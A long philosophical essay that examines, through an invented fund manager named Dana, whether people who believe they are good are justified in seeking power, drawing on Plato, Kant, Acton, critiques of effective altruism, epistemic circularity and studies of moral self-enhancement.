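# When altruists argue that they should have power because they are good

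## What the argument is and who has worried about it

The argument from one's own goodness is "I am good, so it is good that I have more power." People who want to help others use it to conclude that they ought to have more money, office or control. In an invented example, Dana manages a charitable fund that gives away $2 million a year, and she sincerely believes that she is a good person. The founder of a fund that gives away $100 million a year is about to retire and offers Dana control of it, including the right to pick its board. If she declines, the founder will offer it to somebody else.

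Dana reasons that money does more good when people who care about others control it. She cares about others, so she thinks the larger fund will do more good under her than under whoever else might run it, and that she should take it. Once she has it, the same reasoning applies to any further power she could get, such as a government post that sets health spending for a whole country, with no limit on how much she should have.

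Dana would not accept the first step of this argument from a stranger, even though it looks harmless, since good people do run charities and somebody has to. If a man she had never met asked for 100 million dollars a year on the ground that he was good, she would want to see his accounts and talk to people who had worked for him. She has skipped these checks on herself because she feels she already knows she is good.

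### The terms

Dana's reasoning comes most easily to a consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the view as holding that moral properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. These are usually the consequences of the act itself, but in some versions they are the consequences of the motive behind the act or of a general rule. On the simplest version, if the world goes better with Dana in charge, it is right for her to take charge, and how much power she would hold is not in itself an objection. But a consequentialist can count her goodness in her favour only so far as it predicts what she will do with the money. People who are not consequentialists can also use the argument if they think that offices should go to the virtuous and that they are virtuous themselves.

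An altruist is someone who aims at the good of others, whether or not they achieve it. Someone who funds a useless programme for twenty years can still be an altruist. Power is the ability to decide what happens to resources, institutions or other people, even when others disagree. The last condition is important because it distinguishes power from persuasion. If Dana tries to persuade a clinic to change its methods, the clinic can refuse, but it probably can't if she controls most of its budget.

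Trustworthiness is both the disposition and the competence to use power for the people it affects, including when nobody is watching. Plato illustrates competence without the disposition in *The Republic* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, Project Gutenberg). Socrates gets a companion to agree that whoever is best at guarding a thing is also best at stealing it, so the just man, being good at keeping money, turns out to be a thief. The companion knows that something has gone wrong but cannot say what. Skill at looking after money can serve either purpose. Dana's belief that she means well concerns her disposition, though it is only her own report, and has little bearing on her competence.

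Self-deception is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) roughly defines it as a belief that someone acquires and keeps against strong evidence because of a desire or emotion that favours it, but adds that philosophers dispute almost everything about the subject, including the definition. Van Leeuwen, in *Self-Deception* (2013), describes a businesswoman whose firm is showing signs of failure. She has enough information to reach the right conclusion, but she maintains that things are improving and takes out a loan on that basis.

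Philosophers disagree about how she manages this. The traditional model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Self-Deception* describes, treats self-deception as lying to oneself. A liar knows the truth and intentionally gets someone else to believe the opposite, so a self-deceiver must somehow know the truth and believe the opposite as well. This explains why we blame self-deceivers and do not class them with people who have simply made a mistake, but it is strange to hold both beliefs at once. The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that ordinary cases don't require this. On his account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* summarises, it is enough that our desires and emotions bias the way we test what we believe.

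If self-deception were a lie, Dana might hope to catch herself at it by honest introspection, since some part of her would know the truth. If Mele is right, there may be no lie for her to catch. She has read the encouraging grant reports twice and the discouraging ones once, and every step felt like ordinary reading. The plainer sense of self-deception is the useful one for testing her argument. In that sense, she deceives herself if she holds a false belief because it serves her interests and doesn't notice that this is why she holds it.

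The argument has become a matter of debate in effective altruism, a movement that began around 2009 and uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. People who compare charities by results soon ask who should direct the money, and "people who think as we do" is a tempting answer. One critic, Hoffman, thinks many in the movement tacitly accept a version of Dana's reasoning (*Against responsibility*). People were suspicious of such arguments long before the movement began.

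### Plato, Kant and Acton

In the first book of the *Republic*, a visitor called Thrasymachus says that rulers care for their subjects as shepherds care for sheep they plan to eat or sell. Socrates replies that every skill, taken strictly, serves the thing it works on, as a doctor's skill serves the patient and a pilot's serves the sailors. Ruling therefore serves the ruled, so nobody will do it without some kind of wage, which can be money, honour, or a penalty for refusing. Good people will not rule for money, since they would be hirelings if they took it openly and thieves if they took it secretly, and they don't much want honour. They rule to avoid the penalty, which at its worst is to be ruled by someone worse than themselves. They take office as "a necessary evil" (Paul Shorey's translation, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930) when they can find nobody better, or as good, to do it. Socrates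 suggests that this may be why people think it disgraceful to seek office without being compelled.

He returns to the point in the seventh book, where he describes a city whose future rulers have spent years in philosophy and would much rather stay there. The founders make them come back and take turns governing. Socrates says that a state is governed best when its rulers are the most reluctant to rule, and worst when they are the most eager. His reason concerns conflict as much as character. Rulers with a better life to go back to have less to fight for, while those who are hungry for private advantage or in love with ruling will fight their rivals for office and ruin both themselves and the state.

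Plato, like Dana, wanted good people in power, but in his city other people educate the rulers, select them and compel them to serve, whereas Dana proposes to do the selecting herself. She can say that she is reluctant and that a worse person might get the fund if she refuses. The second is the reason Plato gives his good rulers for accepting power. But an eager person can say both things just as easily, and will learn to once people reward reluctance. In a note to the passage, Shorey quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that one can hardly imagine a good despot agreeing to take the job except "as a refuge from intolerable evils". A vacancy at a well-run foundation falls far short of that condition.

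Two thousand years later, Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Second Supplement* (1796) to his essay *Perpetual Peace* that we should not expect philosophers to become kings, and should not wish for it either, because possessing power "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". He gave the example of lawyers, whose emblem is the scales and the sword, and who are tempted to throw the sword onto the scales when they don't tip the way the lawyers want.

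Plato feared people who want office for what they can get out of it. Kant's worry also applies to a philosopher-king who wants nothing for himself, who might still reason worse than before because he no longer has to win an argument to get his way. Dana could likewise keep all her good intentions and become worse at telling which clinics work. Kant's remedy was to let philosophers speak openly while somebody else governed. He argued that philosophers are above suspicion because they are by nature incapable of plotting and lobbying, a claim that favors his own profession. Scholars generally detect irony in the piece, so he may not have been entirely serious. He offered no evidence that power "inevitably" corrupts judgment.

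The most famous statement of the worry comes from the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), in which two historians disagreed about how severely to judge popes. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, had written a history of the papacy that Lord Acton, a Catholic, found astonishingly mild about the Inquisition. On 5 April 1887 Acton wrote that he could not accept Creighton's principle of judging popes and kings, unlike other men, with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong. He thought any presumption should run "against holders of power, increasing as the power increases". Almost immediately afterwards he wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely, and that "there is no worse heresy than that the office sanctifies the holder of it."

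Acton's reason was that courts seldom hold the powerful to account, so historians have to. His test case involved an Italian government that, at the pope's prompting, had put a price on the heads of some escaped subjects, presumably Protestants. Nobody had claimed it, and a papal minister wrote that the pope was growing impatient for news of a killing. By Acton's account, the minister was Charles Borromeo, whom the Church later made a saint. Acton asked what Creighton would call such a man, given that thousands of devout people revered him.

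Acton was telling onlookers where to put the burden of proof. His rule applies fairly easily to Dana. If an outsider with access to the archives should not start by assuming that she does no wrong, she has even less excuse for assuming it, since she stands to gain. The letter is weaker as evidence that power changes people. Acton names rulers and reformers he thought wicked, from Luther to Louis XIV, but doesn't count those he would have acquitted. He also says that great men are almost always bad "even when they exercise influence and not authority", and that authority makes them worse. This mixes two processes, since bad people may be more likely to rise, and office may then corrupt whoever gets it. Even if Dana is good before she takes office, it could still corrupt her.

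Creighton's answer is rarely quoted, but it describes the sincere wrongdoer better than Acton does. He conceded a good deal to Acton but still thought that men who do wrong for an idea or an institution differ from men who do it for themselves, partly because it troubles their consciences less. He offered this as a plea for leniency, but it is alarming for Dana, because it means her conscience will trouble her least when she believes she is acting for others. Creighton also said that a clear and definite ideal of society seemed to him dangerous to the people who have one. His example was the medieval Church, whose ideal led to the Inquisition. He added that the deeds of the men he had studied sometimes differed from what they intended, and even from what they thought they were doing.

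The two agreed more on this point than they seem to. One of Acton's maxims for historians traces crime to *pars melior nostri*, the better part of us. Another is that a good cause proves less in a man's favour than a bad cause proves against him.

### Three people who make the same claim

Suppose three candidates for the large fund each tell its founder, "I am good, and I will use this well." One is lying, one means it but is wrong about himself, and one means it and is right. The founder hears the same sentence from all three, and she may misjudge them because, as Socrates remarks in the *Republic*, people often take the bad for good and the good for bad.

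The liar is a serious problem for the founder, and auditors and courts exist largely because of people like him. He is less of a problem for the argument from one's own goodness, because he does not believe its first premise. He says whatever will get him the money, so showing him a flaw in the reasoning would not change what he does.

The main concern is the person who is sincere and wrong. The argument moves him, he passes any test of sincerity, and he may work harder and give up more than an honest cynic would. Creighton's popes are examples, at least as Creighton reads them. Another example comes from a 2026 comment on Habryka's *Democracy is worth it*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The commenter feared that excusing American colonialism by its results would license similar crimes by people who had persuaded themselves that they were "on the side of Good". The sincere person is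 also the one a sound test can help, because he wants to do good and would have a reason to stop if he found out that he was mistaken about himself.

Some people who make this argument are both sincere and right. Even Acton allowed for exceptions when he wrote "almost always". Most people have met a treasurer or a head teacher who had real power over others, used it for them, and gave it up on time. If Dana is such a person and turns the fund down, patients miss out on a better-run clinic and never learn of it. A test that rejects every candidate is therefore no use. The problem is hard because being sincere and right feels the same as being sincere and wrong. Dana can tell that she isn't lying by noticing that she means what she says, but however strongly she means it, that doesn't show her whether she is right.

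She needs other kinds of evidence, and she can look for it in the order her reasoning relies on it. First she has to write the argument out in steps, because people usually run through it so quickly that it seems like a single thought. Then she has to ask what she could know about whether she is good, apart from her own impression. After that come the questions of whether she would stay the same with fifty times the money, and what her present 2 million a year has achieved that would not have happened without her. She needs to examine separately the claim that someone worse will take the fund if she refuses it, since that claim can hold even when the others fail. She can then settle on a rule for when to refuse power, and on checks that would still work if she turned out to be wrong about herself. All these steps apply to two real cases: FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder said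 he was getting rich in order to give the money away, and the companies building advanced AI.

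## Writing the argument out step by step

Written out in full, Dana's argument has four premises, a conclusion, and a further step that she adds once the fund is hers.

1. I aim at the good of others.
2. I judge well what is good for them and how to bring it about.
3. This power will do more good in my hands than in anyone else's.
4. I will go on aiming and judging this well once I have it.
5. So I should take the power.
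6. That I got it shows that I deserve it.

Even if Dana is well-meaning and shrewd, premise 3 does not follow from the first two, because it compares her with the alternatives and she has assessed only herself. She may be an excellent candidate and still be the third best of five. "Anyone else's" also covers arrangements she hasn't thought of, such as splitting the fund among several managers or leaving it under a board she doesn't pick. Premise 3 also depends on premise 4, which is a prediction, because the fund may run for decades and its last year counts as much as its first.

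A step is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. The step from the first four premises to the fifth line isn't valid yet. Dana has to add that people should do whatever has the best consequences, which a simple consequentialist will grant. She also has to count any downsides of getting the power, such as having to mislead the founder or spend two years fighting a rival. The conclusion then follows, but she still needs evidence that the premises are true. Introspection gives her some evidence about her aims. She needs a record of results to assess her judgement and facts about the other candidates to compare herself with them. For the prediction, she needs to know what happened to other people who gained as much power as she is about to gain.

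The argument needs all four premises to be true, which is easy to forget when you feel sure of each one. Suppose Dana gives the first premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four are true is then about 46 per cent, so the argument is more likely than not to have a false premise. That doesn't mean taking the fund is probably a mistake, since she might do better than the alternative even with mixed motives.

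Step 6 is invalid as it stands. The founder's offer is evidence that Dana is suitable only to the extent that the founder would have been less likely to make it to someone unsuitable. Suppose the odds that Dana is suitable were even beforehand, and the founder would make the offer to 60 per cent of suitable people and 40 per cent of unsuitable ones. The offer then raises the chance that she is suitable from 50 to 60 per cent. If the founder knew only what Dana said about herself, the offer is no evidence that she is suitable. The mistake will matter when the government post comes up, because Dana will cite her control of the fund as proof of her goodness and judgement, although she got the fund on her own word that she had both.

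### From knowing best to being in charge

Political philosophers have argued about whether good judgement justifies power without considering whether the person who has it is good. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), David Estlund objected to the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best. He called this the expert/boss fallacy and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but says that this leaves open who should rule, so some further principle has to connect the two. He proposes that expertise can justify authority only if the claim to have it is generally acceptable, and he thinks that reasonable doubts among the citizens are enough to defeat that claim.

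His opponent, the economist Bryan Caplan, answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if one can say it accurately, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He has a point against a bare headcount. But his reason works only if the claim is accurate, and Dana can't assume it is, since she is still trying to find out whether she knows best.

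Another defender of rule by the well informed, Jason Brennan, argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote, according to the blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. If he is right, Dana has a reason to keep incompetent people away from the fund, but that is not yet a reason to appoint her.

I think Dana has a decent answer to Estlund's question for the fund but a poor one for the government post. The founder may hand the fund to whomever she likes, so Dana can say that the founder made her boss. If Dana sets health spending for a whole country, she will be deciding for taxpayers and patients who had no part in choosing her, and saying "I am good" does not tell them who made her boss.

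### Hoffman's argument from responsibility

People can also reach Dana's conclusion through an argument that starts with giving things up, which Hoffman described as a warning in his 2017 essay. He thinks the people around him apply utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism on which the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, in a way that implies two claims. One is that you, personally, are responsible for everything that happens. The other is that everyone must judge from a common point of view instead of their own. If you accept both, and also believe that a few thousand dollars can reliably save a life, then in a sense nothing is yours. The price of a cup of coffee could have fed a poor family for a day, so you may buy the coffee only if it does more good than that.

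So far you have made demands only on yourself, but other people use their money badly too. Hoffman imagines Alice, who gives to a society for curing rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob, who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation. If you could give one of them more money, you would choose Bob. If you are Bob, nothing changes from the common point of view, so you should still want the money to go to Bob, even if it has to come from Alice. You can't reply that people are entitled to keep what is theirs, because you already gave up that principle in the coffee example. "What you're willing to do to yourself, you'll be willing to do to others," Hoffman writes. You now respect Alice's autonomy only as a personal preference, or as a concession because she won't put up with more. You end up feeling obliged, and therefore entitled, to move as much control as possible to yourself.

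The step from Bob's coffee to Alice's money is weaker than it looks. People can waive their own claims without thinking that nobody has such claims. Someone who gives away half her salary out of generosity can still think her neighbours are entitled to keep all of theirs. The step works only for someone who gave up her own money because she thinks no such entitlements exist. Hoffman's real target is therefore narrower than "people who take responsibility", though some consequentialists do think this way about property.

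Hoffman adds a variant for people who think someone else is a better candidate for power. By the same reasoning, they should support that person and give them whatever they can. He thinks this explains why some effective altruists make bids for power while others, paralysed by having to weigh every consequence for the universe, want someone to tell them what to do and how much is enough. The first group sees from this that there is a demand for leaders.

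If Dana backs her colleague Tom for the fund instead of herself, she gains less from being wrong and can watch him from outside. But the premises are otherwise the same, and they still depend on her judgement, which now has to pick out good people as well as good clinics. She may also examine the argument less closely because it feels selfless. If her only evidence is that Tom says the right things, that evidence is weak because, as Hoffman points out, anyone can claim to be acquiring power for the greater good. His historical example is the Roman emperors who divided the empire and chose a colleague to govern the other half. This occasionally worked very well, but the two halves were rivals as often as allies.

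Hoffman's objection to seeking control applies even to sincere altruists. He reduces their plan to two steps: acquire control over everything, then use it for the good of all sentient beings. The first step serves almost any goal, including enriching one's family or spreading one's religion, so the altruist should expect many talented competitors with directly opposed interests and methods much like her own. Hoffman says that such plans have always failed before reaching the second step. The world is then left with the effects of what the altruist did while seeking control, such as withholding information that others might misuse or telling people simplified stories to make them easier to steer.

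"Every time" is too strong, and he doesn't list the attempts, but the point about the first step doesn't depend on that claim. That point means Dana's actions before she takes over the fund are poor evidence of what she will do afterwards, because an ambitious cynic would have done most of the same things.

He also accuses the doctrine of universal responsibility of massive double-counting. If everyone is responsible for everything, the total responsibility is many times larger than what there is to be responsible for. He illustrates the problem with matched donations. Suppose two donors each have a dollar and plan to give it to a charity that does 3 units of good per dollar. Another charity, which does 2 units per dollar, persuades the first donor to offer to match the second donor's gift to it. The first donor expects his dollar to bring in hers as well, so he credits himself with 4 units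 instead of 3. She reasons the same way and accepts. Together they claim 8 units of good, but their two dollars do only 4, and would have done 6 without the match.

### What readers replied

A commenter on Hoffman's blog objected that double-counting is about who gets the praise and isn't a problem for consequentialism as a theory. That seems right about the theory, since a careful consequentialist in the example would have avoided the error by asking what the other donor was going to do with her dollar anyway. Hoffman replied that double-counting leads people to put their money in the wrong place, and that he was criticising the practice he saw, not what the best utilitarian philosophers say. Dana could easily make the same mistake by crediting herself with everything the 100 million dollars a year achieves, when another competent manager would have achieved most of it.

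The same commenter denied that anyone is responsible for everything. On the basic consequentialist view, you are responsible for what is within your control, since "ought implies can". Another reader made a similar point, adding that responsibility doesn't require you to control everything. This is a good answer to the paralysis that Hoffman describes. It is less help with ambition, because the founder's offer would change what is within Dana's control. Each new office lets her affect more things and so, on this view, makes her responsible for more. Still, the readers were right that you can be responsible for something without taking control of it. Dana can feel responsible for how the clinics do and conclude that they do best when she leaves them alone. To get from responsibility to control, she needs to believe that her decisions will be better than theirs, so her argument still depends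 on her second and third premises.

One reader thought that utilitarians have their own reasons to leave people free. People usually understand their own preferences better than anyone else does, so a rational utilitarian will give them as much autonomy as she can. This is arguably why John Stuart Mill was a liberal. The argument is sound, but it gives the weakest protection in the case that matters most here, because it gives Dana a reason to defer to others when they know best, and Dana feels sure that this time they don't.

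Others said they had never met anyone who held the view. One, who loosely identified as an effective altruist, asked Hoffman to argue against specific statements by specific people. Hoffman conceded that people don't state the view outright but said their other beliefs imply it. His evidence is his own acquaintance with the movement, and he wrote in the essay he was "very much not sure" he was right about one part of the diagnosis. So he has shown how a sincere altruist can reason her way to seeking control, but not how many have.

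Months later, a reader asked whether persuading people to share one's values was also a bid for universal control, and in reply he narrowed his criticism. He doesn't object to people who set no limit on their influence, or who try to persuade others by means that work only if what they say is true. He objects to reducing other people's ability to act so that more decisions pass through oneself, and he calls even that always unfortunate, not always wrong. By this standard, Dana could take over a fund that one person already controls without reducing anybody else's say, but picking a board that will never outvote her probably would reduce it.

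### Checking a gauge against itself

Dana may accept all this and decide to test her premises, starting with her own goodness. She reviews ten hard decisions from her years at the small fund, judges each by her conscience, and finds that she acted well in all ten. She concludes that her conscience is reliable.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented a case with the same structure, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne's car has a highly reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full" and so believes that the tank is full. From the reading and this belief, she concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does this on many days, with many different readings, and the gauge is right every time. She then concludes by ordinary induction that it is reliable, without ever having opened the tank.

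Most people feel that she has learned nothing about the gauge, but it is hard to say why. She hasn't assumed her conclusion as a premise, and every belief she formed along the way was true. Vogel aimed the case at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that theory, each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified, and so, it seems, is her conclusion. Stewart Cohen showed that the same problem arises for any theory that lets us learn things from a source before we know that the source is reliable. Such a theory also lets us use those things to certify the source, which makes knowledge too easy to get. We could avoid this by requiring that we establish a source's reliability first, but then we would need another source to establish it with, and another for that one. Since we have only so many sources, we would end up reasoning in a circle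 or knowing nothing.

*Tell Me You Love Me*, by Titelbaum, gives what seems to me the most useful diagnosis. It starts from the old idea that an investigation can't support a conclusion if it could never have undermined it. Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation", which he defines by three conditions. Before she starts, she has no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She knows that nothing she is going to do will justify her in believing that it is unreliable. And she knows that if it is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows all three to hold together, apart from a few odd cases involving things like memory loss. A broken gauge was as certain to pass Roxanne's test as a working one, so the result shouldn't change the probability she assigns to the gauge being reliable.

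In his other example, the King of England has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer, and orders him to tell the court about his conquests. If the rumour is true, the jester is to tell true stories, and if it is false, he is to make up convincing ones. The King hears convincing stories, which happen to be true. He still can't tell whether the rumour is true, because his order meant he would hear convincing stories either way.

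Dana's review of her ten decisions has the same fault if she judges them with the same conscience that approved them at the time. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. If Dana's conscience leaned towards her own advantage, she would approve of the decisions when she made them and again on review, and report ten out of ten.

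The comparison is a little unfair to Dana, though. Roxanne's procedure can never reveal an error in her gauge, but Dana's conscience sometimes condemns what she has done, and she may remember thinking differently at the time. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that it is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable solely because he says so, but that when he has given a rich body of testimony, we can use it critically to judge how reliable he is. If Dana rereads her old letters looking for places where she excused in herself what she blamed in a colleague, she could find some, and that would count against the reliability of her conscience.

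Writing the argument out can catch only some errors. In a discussion of eyesight reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman points out that a randomly unreliable faculty would reveal its unreliability by producing masses of inconsistent beliefs, but a systematically unreliable one might not. A bias in one's own favour is systematic, so Dana's verdicts on herself could be perfectly consistent because they all err in the same direction. To find that out, she needs an independent check, such as the judgement of people who lost funding under her or the results of programmes she was sure about.

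### The reply that everyone has to trust themselves

Dana can reasonably reply that this holds her conscience to a stricter standard than anyone applies to their own eyes. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that same source. He thinks it plausible that sense perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I can check by looking or by taking a photograph, but somebody has to look at the photograph too, so both checks rely on eyesight to test eyesight.

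Alston argues that if a perceptual belief can be justified without our first having to justify a belief in perception, then a long record of correct perceptions can justify the belief that perception is reliable, even though the argument is circular. But such an argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the conclusion, since that person will doubt the premises too. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, Foley similarly argues that nobody can get an assurance of their own reliability that doesn't beg the question, but that any remotely normal life requires us to trust ourselves anyway. Why, then, should Dana's trust in her own goodness be any worse?

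For everyday purposes, trusting her moral sense is no different from trusting her eyesight. She has to decide whether to keep a promise or report a colleague, and she can only use her own moral sense, corrected by what she learns from others. If she refused to use it until she had proved it sound, she couldn't act at all. But she can turn down the fund and carry on with her life, and somebody else will run it, so necessity doesn't excuse the circular reasoning here as it does with eyesight.

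Dana's conscience also isn't basic in Alston's sense, at least for what she claims about it. Perhaps nobody can test human moral judgement as a whole without using moral judgement. But Dana claims that her own judgement is good enough to direct 100 million dollars a year, and other people can use theirs to check that. Alston remarks that asking a second person to look for the goldfinch hardly changes the logic, because the second person also uses eyesight. A second person does make a good deal of difference, though, when the question is whether one particular person's eyesight is reliable.

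The reply also applies to people other than Dana. If everyone may trust themselves without proof, so may the rival candidate and the patients who want a say in how the clinics run. Foley himself goes on to argue that an account of the trust we should have in other people's opinions can be built from the trust we can reasonably have in our own. An entitlement that everyone shares equally can't support premise 3, which says that Dana would use this power better than anyone else. Alston saw a similar difficulty in a later passage, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own track record can show that it is, but saying so doesn't help distinguish reliable practices from disreputable ones.

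Dana may need to satisfy only herself when she decides how to live. But when she claims power over others, she also has to convince them, and they can reasonably doubt her claim. By Alston's own account, a circular argument is no use against such doubts.

She may come to share them. The encyclopedia reports Michael Bergmann's argument that once you have a reason to doubt a source, you can't restore your trust in it by consulting it again, because you have lost your justification for the beliefs you would be relying on. Roxanne merely lacked information about her gauge, whereas Dana knows that she is using hers to judge whether she should control fifty times as much money, and that she would like the answer to be yes. How much this should shake her depends on how accurately people judge their own goodness when they have something to gain, which has to be settled with evidence about other people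 as well as about her.

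## Testing the belief that you are good

Dana is sure that she means well, and she is sincere. Like the founder's offer, her certainty is evidence that she is suitable only if suitable people are more likely to have it than unsuitable ones. She can work out how strong this evidence is with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### A calculation with invented numbers

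Suppose that 1,000 people seek posts like this one and that 100 of them would use the post well. The base rate, which is the share who would use it well before you count any evidence about the individual, is 10 per cent. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the people who would use the post well sincerely think they are good, and that 80 per cent of the rest think so too. Then 815 people believe in their own goodness, and 95 of them, or just under 12 per cent, would use the post well. Dana's sincerity therefore raises the chance that she would use it well from 10 per cent to just under 12 per cent.

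Suppose she has a record that required some sacrifice and that other people have checked. Perhaps she closed a programme she had founded when an outside evaluator found that it wasn't helping patients, and then published the evaluation. If 60 per cent of the people who would use the post well have a record like that, and 10 per cent of the rest do, then 150 of the 1,000 people have one, and 60 of those 150 would use the post well. Her record therefore raises the probability that she would use the post well from 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

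The rule is easiest to apply to odds. Dana starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by how many times more common the evidence is among suitable people than among unsuitable ones. The multiplier is about 1.2 for the belief and 6 for the record. The belief is weak evidence even though almost every suitable person holds it, because most unsuitable people hold it too.

A higher base rate would change the answers, but the belief would still add only a few points. If half of all the seekers would use the post well, the belief raises the chance that Dana would use it well from 50 per cent to 54, while the record alone raises it to 86. The belief would be worth as much as the record only if no more than about 16 per cent of unsuitable people held it. So the invented figure that most needs checking is the 80 per cent, the share of unsuitable people who think they are good.

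### Predicted and actual generosity

People commonly say they are kinder than their peers, which could mean that they think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, ran experiments to find out which. They asked students to predict how they and other students would act if given a chance to be generous, then compared the predictions with what students did when the chance was real. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures from this work and from a study of voting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

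| Choice | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

The students overestimated other people's generosity a little and their own a lot. In another experiment, they expected to give away about half of a $5 fee and thought others would give $1.80, but the average gift was $1.53, according to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001). The gifts totaled $19.89, so only 13 students can have faced the real choice, and the result would be weak evidence without the others. The same release describes an experiment in which students could do a tedious task themselves or give it to someone else, who was sometimes a ten-year-old girl. Many predicted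 that they would spare the girl. Most of those who actually had to choose took the easier task, and they were just as likely to do so when the girl got the tedious one.

Epley and Dunning's last two studies suggest that this is partly because people use base rates to predict what others will do, but are unwilling to use them to predict their own behaviour. Dunning describes a later experiment in which students imagined seeing someone spill a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent, whether alone or in a group of three. For other students they predicted 72 per cent alone and 50 per cent in the group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50 per cent helped alone and 23 per cent in the group. The students overestimated how helpful everyone would be, but they knew that others would help less in a group and didn't expect the same of themselves.

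Dana might object that she can be too optimistic and still know herself better than anyone else. If everyone overstates their chance of voting by the same amount, those who say they will vote are still the most likely to vote. Dunning tested this too, and in one study of voting, people's predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Predictions by strangers who had five pieces of information about them had a correlation of 0.48. So Dana does have some self-knowledge, at least about a definite act in the near future, but a stranger with a few facts can predict that act almost as well.

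Most of this evidence concerns students and small sums, and some of it may apply only to certain cultures. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) found that people from collectivist cultures, which stress duties to the group, generally predicted their own generosity more accurately. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted.

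### Thinking yourself better than other people

In her third premise, Dana compares herself with everyone else who might run the fund, so she has to be right about them as well as about herself.

Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, surveyed inmates because prisoners were unlikely to be above average in kindness or honesty. The 85 inmates were aged 18 to 34 and held in south-east England, most of them for violence or robbery (Jarrett 2014, *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*). They answered anonymously, and rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine traits, which included morality, generosity and trustworthiness. They also rated themselves above the average member of the community on every trait except being law-abiding, on which they rated themselves average.

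That result comes from a small sample, and a criminal conviction doesn't measure kindness. In *Altruism Behind Bars*, Gummerum and Hanoch (2012) gave 50 male inmates and 50 other men of similar age a sum to share with someone else, and the inmates behaved more altruistically. Some of the prisoners may therefore have been right about their generosity, though it is much harder to believe that they were as law-abiding as everyone else.

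A later study, *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners* (Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2020), looked at how prisoners keep up these opinions. It surveyed 85 men in two British prisons, most of them sex offenders, and 67 men outside. The prisoners thought they had planned their crimes less than the typical inmate had and were less likely to reoffend. They also distanced themselves from the men they had been when they committed the crimes. Those who did this more, and denied more, viewed their own worst trait more favourably. Dana does something similar if she blames her one bad year on inexperience but a colleague's on his character.

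It can be reasonable to rate yourself above the average person. You know yourself well and strangers hardly at all, so you have good reason to rate strangers nearer the middle of the scale. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to separate this reasonable part of the gap from the rest. In their main analysis, 270 people rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, using a scale from 1 to 7. For trustworthiness, they gave themselves 6.1 on average and the average person 4.3.

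The method starts from how similarly people describe themselves. Someone who describes herself much as everyone else does has good reason to think that others are like her, so she can justify only a small gap between her ratings of herself and of them. Nearly everyone claimed to be honest and fair, so the participants should have rated the average person highly on moral traits too, but they didn't. By this measure, more than nine-tenths of the gap on moral traits was irrational. Some irrational inflation appeared in 90 per cent of people on moral traits, 81 per cent on traits of ability and drive, such as being hard-working, and 50 per cent on sociability.

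Tappin and McKay had only ratings, so they could not have identified a participant who really was more honest than the rest. They also disagree with Epley and Dunning about where the mistake lies. Epley and Dunning found that people misjudge themselves more than they misjudge others, while Tappin and McKay think most people's claims to be moral are about equally legitimate, and the fallacy is to deny others the leeway we give ourselves. The two accounts can't both be completely right, but either one weakens Dana's third premise, because it leaves her with no good reason to think she is better than the other candidates.

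Dana should also ask what she means when she thinks of herself as good. *Holier Than Thou?*, from Chicago Booth, describes research by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley suggesting that people think they are less evil than others, which is a more modest belief than thinking they are holier. If Dana mostly means that she would never steal from the fund, she may well be right, but that doesn't show she would spend it well.

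*Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, a follow-up by Tappin and McKay, compared such opinions with what people did with money. Each of its two studies had more than 800 participants. In one, a player could send some of 20 cents to a partner; the researchers tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to send back. In the other, a player could share 30 cents with a stranger or keep it all. How far people irrationally rated themselves above others had no meaningful relation to how much they sent, returned or shared.

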